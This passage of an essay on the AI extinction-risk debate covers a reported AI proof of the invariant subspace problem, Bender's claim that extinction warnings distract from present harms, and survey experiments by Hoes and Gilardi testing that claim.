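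In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. When an operator rotates ordinary space about an axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always exists in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. In symbols, for every bounded linear operator T on such a space H (complex, separable and infinite-dimensional), is there a closed subspace M with

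{0} ≠ M ≠ H and T(M) ⊆ M?

Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator for which no such M exists. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers.

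The proof shows that language models can produce something new, so people can no longer take comfort, as they could in 2023, in the idea that they cannot. It does not settle whether Claude understands mathematics in the sense Goudarzi meant. Nor is it evidence that AI will endanger humanity, because a system can be inventive without having harmful goals or any means of acting on them. But dangerous systems would probably need to solve problems that people have not solved, so the result removes one reason for thinking such systems impossible.

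### The distraction argument

In her tweet, Bender accuses "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, heavy energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem. She recommends responding like Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog whose friends usually unmask the monster as an ordinary criminal. Her claim about motive is hard to test from outside, but researchers can study whether the warnings distract people. Company leaders might try to distract the public and fail, or distract it without meaning to.

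Swoboda and colleagues break down the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Such talk is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, turning discussion towards the future and leading politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. They find little evidence for most of these links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

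These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased text out of training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while others read nothing. All then rated statements about AI's possible effects. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that stylistic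 differences would not affect the ratings.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change compared with people who read no headlines.

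| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are rises, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They needed the correction because they had registered 69, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four would be expected to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect there between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a small distraction effect remains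 possible.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. But they rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulation as an open question. Bender's complaint was about companies escaping scrutiny, so the most important part of it remains untested. Even if the warnings do distract people from present harms, they could still be true.

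### The December 2025 introduction

Goudarzi returned to the dispute in her introduction to the anniversary issue, writing that some people expect AI to reach human-level cognition soon, while others think current capabilities cannot be scaled that far. In 2023 she had called human-like capabilities "science fictionish", but here she puts the expectation of them first and presents it as a position that serious people hold.

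Goudarzi's two contributors stress uncertainty. Abi Olvera writes that "no one is certain how AI might ultimately influence the world". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh urges everyone to stay alert and calls the lack of agreement "a radical uncertainty overlaid on our global future". Goudarzi does not mention extinction or ask why AI's builders continue.

Editors are usually reserved when introducing other writers, which is a simpler explanation for Goudarzi's change of tone than a change of mind. She may have changed her mind, as two and a half years of progress in AI had given her reason to, but her own writing still stresses present harms. She writes that new kinds of misinformation are "easier to distribute at scale than ever". The Bulletin's board had also set out both sides of the dispute in January 2024 without choosing between them. A second opinion piece about extinction would be a fairer comparison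 with the comment of May 2023, but there isn't one.
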